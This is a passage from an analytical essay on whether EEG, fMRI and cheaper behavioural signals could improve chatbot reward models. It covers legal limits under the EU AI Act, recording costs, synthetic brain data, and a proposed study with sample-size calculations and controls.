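Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except those used for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals count satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not pain or fatigue. An annotation company that used EEG to measure how much its staff enjoyed each answer could break the law, while one that measured only tiredness probably would not. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. This exemption may cover laboratory studies, but probably not routine labelling for a commercial chatbot.

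Neural privacy laws mainly protect the people whose signals a company records. A neural predictor doesn't require recordings from the chatbot's eventual users, so these laws would do little to protect them from a model trained to provoke reactions. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques might apply, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

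## Which data to collect, and how to test whether they help

After getting annotators' consent, a developer has to choose what to record. Most of the information that a click leaves out can be collected more cheaply than with a brain scan. For each kind of information, the table lists the cheapest source likely to be good enough for training a model.

| Missing signal | Cheapest adequate source | What it measures | Main confound | Cost and scale |
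|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory qualities | Judgements of which of three things is the odd one out | How similar things look, sound, smell or feel to people | Names and general knowledge affect the answers | Cheap online for pictures and sounds; touch and smell need physical samples |
| Strength of preference | A rating, or the most someone would pay for the better answer | How much better one answer seems | People use scales and money differently | A few seconds; stated payments added 6–10% to the time per comparison |
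| Confidence | A stated chance of choosing the same answer again, with some pairs repeated | How settled the choice is | People remember their first answer | A few seconds, plus the full price of each repeat |
| Attention | Marks on the passages that mattered | What the person thinks influenced them | People may mark what is easy to justify | Some extra time; an eye tracker adds detail but needs equipment |
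| Felt emotion | A private rating straight after reading | Feelings the person notices and will admit | Politeness, and feelings nobody notices | A few seconds |
| Effort | Response time, adjusted for the length of the answers | Time spent beyond ordinary reading | Distraction | Almost free on any annotation website |

Odd-one-out judgements are useful for sensory qualities because people can make them without having words for the difference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a project that trained a model on such judgements, used it to label a much larger set of photographs, and fine-tuned vision models on the labelled photographs. The vision models' similarity judgements then matched people's more closely, and the models learned new categories from fewer examples.

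The same method should work for fabrics or perfumes, but ordinary screens and loudspeakers can't convey touch or smell. A developer would have to post samples to people or bring people to a laboratory, so these datasets will probably stay small. Brain recordings don't solve this problem, because someone in a scanner also needs a sample.

Felt emotion has the weakest source in the table. A rating misses irritation that the reader didn't notice or was too polite to report, so a recording has the best chance of adding information here.

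### What the instruments offer

The table compares the different strengths of EEG, fNIRS and fMRI. The descriptions follow Donoso, who rates the cost of fNIRS as medium. The prices come from *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), in which Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues surveyed what recording services charge and warn that the figures are rough.

| | EEG | fNIRS | fMRI |
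|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial resolution | Low | Low to medium | High |
| Temporal resolution | High (milliseconds) | Medium | Low (seconds) |
| Coverage | Cortex | Surface of the cortex | Whole brain |
| Portable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price per hour | $263 | Medium | $935, or $1,093 with a stronger magnet |
| Example datasets | 8–48 people, 12–80 hours | 25 people watching or playing games | 3–4 people, 43–160 hours |

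The EEG and fMRI datasets in the last row are public collections of responses to photographs. A laboratory that owns its equipment may pay much less per session than these prices suggest. *Latent neural source recovery via transcoding of simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2020) put an EEG session at under $10 once a laboratory had about $50,000 of equipment, and an fMRI session at $600–1,200.

Price per hour is also a poor guide to price per response. In one EEG dataset, people saw ten photographs a second, while in one fMRI dataset they saw one every ten seconds because blood flow changes slowly. At the prices in the table, each response cost about 1 cent with EEG and $2.60 with fMRI. EEG would lose most of that advantage with chatbot answers, which take much longer to read than a photograph takes to see.

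Banville and colleagues tested how well models could identify what people had been looking at from brain recordings. With similar amounts of training data, more precise instruments generally worked better. Accuracy kept rising as each person contributed more hours, but adding more people helped little. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* similarly recommends recording a few people for tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. This poses a difficulty for training chatbots, which have to serve people whose brains haven't been recorded.

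Data from one instrument can also improve predictions of another's recordings. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) used fMRI to improve predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, even though fMRI is at least a hundred times slower. The improvement grew with the amount of fMRI data.

### When brain data are worth the money

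*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests collecting brain data when "the information of interest cannot be elicited through behavior", or when brain data provide more information per dollar than behavioural data. The second condition is a high bar, according to the paper, because behavioural data are cheap to collect and often less noisy.

The roadmap compares the information rates of speech, other behaviour and decoded brain activity. One estimate puts speech at 39 bits per second, and another puts a wide range of human behaviour at no more than 10. The highest rates it found for decoding brain activity were 13.3 bits per second for speech from implanted electrodes, 6.95 for text from fMRI, 1.31 for free spelling with EEG, and 0.078 for fNIRS. One EEG method reached 16.9, but it relies on responses to flickering stimuli, which are less relevant to training a language model.

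These rates measure how quickly a decoder can recover words, images or intended movements. A recording probably contains far less information about whether someone liked an answer, but these rates don't measure that.

Annotation currently uses very little of what people could say, and a developer should try using more of it before paying for a scanner. Even fNIRS compares well with an ordinary preference label, because a click every two minutes carries at most 0.008 bits per second. But the same person could also spend half a minute explaining the choice aloud.

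We can also express the price of a recording in labels. If an annotator earns $30 an hour and compares 30 pairs of answers in that time, each label costs $1. Recording EEG during a comparison adds about $8.80, and fMRI adds about $31. In the simplified model by Lewis and colleagues, the developer would therefore do better to buy more labels unless the exchange rate ρ is above roughly 9 for EEG or 31 for fMRI.

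The case for brain data is stronger where no amount of additional behavioural data would help. The roadmap's candidates include moral judgement, social intuition, and hidden states such as malice or sycophancy, which may not match a person's behaviour. A developer can only establish that behavioural data is inadequate by first asking people good questions, and most preference datasets don't include them.

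### Synthetic brain data

A neural predictor could make brain data almost free once someone has paid for the recordings it learns from. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most ambitious example, TRIBE v2, which predicts the fMRI response that video, sound and text would evoke. The researchers trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it mainly on 695 other people.

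Its predictions matched a group's average response more closely than most members' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its correlation with the group average was nearly 0.4, about twice the median participant's. This can happen because one person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that averaging removes.

A prediction of the average can't show how Mara's reaction differs from Tom's. D'Ascoli and colleagues improved predictions for individuals by fine-tuning the model on up to an hour of each person's recordings, but a developer would again need a scanner to make those recordings.

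TRIBE v2 is also weakest where Donoso most needs it. Its accuracy was two to three times lower in regions beneath the cortex, including the ventral striatum. It has no inputs for smell, touch or balance, and it models brain activity during watching and listening, not during a choice between two answers. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) adds that the original evaluation left out some basic features of the sensory brain, such as how early visual areas map positions in the field of view.

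Synthetic recordings can still be useful. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to identify which photograph a person was viewing, using that person's brain scan. They trained the decoders on real scans and on TRIBE v2's predicted responses to new photographs, then tested them only on real scans.

When real scans were scarce, the synthetic ones improved accuracy by up to 68% relative to training without them. In one dataset, a simple decoder trained on about 4 hours of real scans per person plus synthetic data did as well as one trained on 13 hours of real scans. Beyond a certain amount, adding more synthetic data stopped helping or made the decoder worse. Shuffling the predicted responses between photographs reduced accuracy, so the match between photograph and response mattered.

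*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) found a similar benefit from synthetic data for kinds of object missing from the real scans. On one measure of image quality, the synthetic data recovered between 40% and 82% of what three decoders had lost.

These are good results for reading brain scans, where scans are scarce, but training a chatbot to judge answers as people do is a different problem. Like synthetic gaze, a synthetic brain response adds no information beyond what is in the stimulus, though it may help a model that has few labels. Benchetrit and colleagues attribute their gains to the greater variety of pictures and the pattern of responses that people share.

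*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that predictions of brain responses depend on the pretrained models that supply the predictor's features. TRIBE v2, for example, uses features from a Llama 3 model for text. If a chatbot improved after training on the brain responses TRIBE v2 predicts for text, part of the gain might come from Llama 3 rather than from the brain data. Researchers could test this by training the same chatbot directly on the Llama 3 features and comparing the gains.

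### A study to separate the positions

Existing studies can't settle the dispute because each compares a signal only with plain text or plain labels, not with cheaper alternatives. A better study would have the same people judge the same answers while researchers record all these kinds of data at once. The researchers could then train otherwise identical reward models on different parts of the data.

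Suppose 20 people each compare 300 pairs of chatbot answers, 6,000 comparisons in total, while wearing an EEG cap and sitting in front of an eye tracker. For each pair, they click the answer they prefer, then rate how much better it is and explain why. Because the click comes first, the researchers can separate the response time, gaze and EEG recorded during the choice from those recorded during the explanation. People may read differently when they expect to explain themselves, so some sessions should leave out the rating and explanation.

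At the prices above, recording EEG for 6,000 comparisons would cost about $52,600 on top of $6,000 for the labels. The table shows what other data the same $58,600 could buy. It assumes that a rating and critique take one extra minute, and that other annotators supply the additional comparisons.

| Training data | What $58,600 buys |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | The original 6,000 comparisons, for only $6,000 |
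| More labels | 58,600 comparisons |
| Labels, ratings and critiques | About 39,000 comparisons |
| Labels, response times and gaze | Depends on the price of eye tracking |
| Labels and EEG | 6,000 comparisons |

Researchers should also compare the models on only the 6,000 shared comparisons, which would show whether a signal adds new information, regardless of its cost. They should test response times separately, without gaze, because a timer costs almost nothing.

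EEG can't test Donoso's idea of a value signal from the ventral striatum, so a few participants should repeat some comparisons in an fMRI scanner. Scanning all 6,000 would cost about $187,000.

### What the models should predict

The models should be tested on how well they predict each person's later, considered judgement, since any model given the original click could simply repeat it. Two weeks afterwards, participants would see some of the pairs again without being shown their first choices. They would have as much time as they liked, a list of factual errors in each answer, and a short argument for each side. They would say which answer they would rather have received.

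This judgement isn't perfect either, because people can be persuaded by a clever argument or try to look consistent. Some participants should therefore give it twice, several weeks apart, to show how closely any model could be expected to match it.

There are two tests. In the first, the model receives a recording of a person reading two answers and must predict that person's considered judgement. This shows whether the recording reveals more about a judgement than the label and text do. In the second, the model uses recordings during training but receives only text afterwards, as a deployed chatbot would. Harada and Oseki gave their decoder EEG for the test sentences too, so its higher accuracy is relevant to the first test.

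The text-only test should use new people, new topics, and both at once. A model tested on familiar people could score well because it had learned that one of them always likes short answers. On familiar topics, it might score well because it had learned that people dislike a certain kind of medical advice. Neither score would show that it had learned how people evaluate answers in general.

### Controls for the signals

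Mismatched recordings are a stricter control than random noise, and they can break the link in different places:

- The same person's recording from another pair of answers of similar length keeps that person's habits but removes the connection to the text.
- Another person's recording from the same pair keeps the connection to the text but removes the personal reaction.
- A synthetic recording of the same pair keeps only what the predictor can work out from the text.

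If another person's recording helps as much as the participant's own, the useful information is shared between readers, and a model might be able to learn it from text. A benefit that depends on the participant's own recording is better evidence that the click left out something personal.

The study of preferences needs two controls like those that researchers already use when they fine-tune models on brain recordings. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) includes a model trained on the same episodes of the television series *Friends* without the brain scans, to separate the effect of the brain data from that of training on more *Friends*. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) includes a speech model trained to match a language model's internal activity instead of a brain's.

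### How many comparisons it needs

Harada and Oseki's EEG decoder raised accuracy from 79.3% to 82.9%. To detect a rise of that size with 80% power, meaning that the study would find a real effect four times out of five, the number of independent pairs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.793 × 0.207 + 0.829 × 0.171] / (0.829 − 0.793)² ≈ 1,850

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two accuracies, and the denominator is their squared difference.

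This is for an unpaired design, in which each model gets its own test pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs takes fewer pairs, because most are easy or hard for both models. About 600 are enough if exactly one model is right on 10% of them, and about 1,200 if that share is 20%.

Harada and Oseki built their 3,640 test pairs from only 400 sentences, 140 of them positive. They divided the sentences into ten groups, each with 14 positive sentences and about 26 neutral or negative ones. Within each group, they paired every positive sentence with each of the neutral or negative ones, which gives 14 × 26 = 364 pairs. Errors on these pairs are not independent, because if the decoder gives one positive sentence a very low score, it may get all 26 of that sentence's pairs wrong.

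A standard correction shows how much this could matter. If results for pairs with the same positive sentence correlate at 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 3,640 pairs are worth about

3,640 / (1 + 25 × 0.2) ≈ 607

independent ones. The true number would be lower still, because pairs share their neutral and negative sentences as well. Without using any sentence twice, Harada and Oseki could have made only 140 pairs. A study with 1,850 fully separate pairs needs 3,700 different texts.

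The same problem applies to participants. We learn less about people in general from a hundred judgements by one person than from one judgement each by a hundred people. The analysis should therefore treat both the texts and the participants as samples, and the test needs many participants even if the training recordings come from only a few. The new participants in the text-only test don't need EEG, so a large group is affordable.

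The figure of 1,850 is also optimistic in other ways:

- People's own preferences are harder to predict than whether a film review is positive. If a model starts at 65% accuracy, detecting the same gain of 3.6 points takes about 2,700 pairs.
- Dividing the 5% level between four planned comparisons raises the original figure to about 2,600.
- If the real gain is half as large, the study needs about 7,700 pairs.

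Retraining the same reward model can change its accuracy by several points, as the gaze experiments showed. Adding more test pairs doesn't remove this variation, so researchers need to train each version many times and report the average.

### Which result would favour which position

If the model with more plain labels predicted new people's considered judgements as well as any other model with the same budget, that would be the strongest evidence that text carries enough information. It would be further evidence if synthetic recordings worked as well as real ones.

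If ratings and critiques worked better than the larger number of plain labels, and neither gaze nor EEG improved on them, the problem would be the form of the label. An advantage for response times would be harder to classify, because they are implicit signals but don't require the equipment Donoso has in mind.

For Donoso's hypothesis to hold, brain recordings would have to improve on ratings, critiques, response times and gaze combined, and the improvement would have to disappear with mismatched recordings. The improvement should also hold in the text-only test, since a deployed chatbot has no access to its users' brains. If the recordings helped on the shared 6,000 comparisons but other data helped more at equal cost, Donoso would be right about what text leaves out, but brain recordings would not yet be the best way to supply it.

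The objection to copying involuntary reactions would gain support if using recordings improved predictions of people's first clicks but did not improve, or even worsened, predictions of their considered judgements. A more direct test would be to train one chatbot to raise the predicted brain signal and another to match considered judgements, then ask new people about both chatbots' answers immediately and again two weeks later. If people liked the brain-signal chatbot's answers at first but regretted them two weeks later, the signal would be a bad reward. If they were still satisfied, the worry about harm would look weaker, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to making a reaction the goal.
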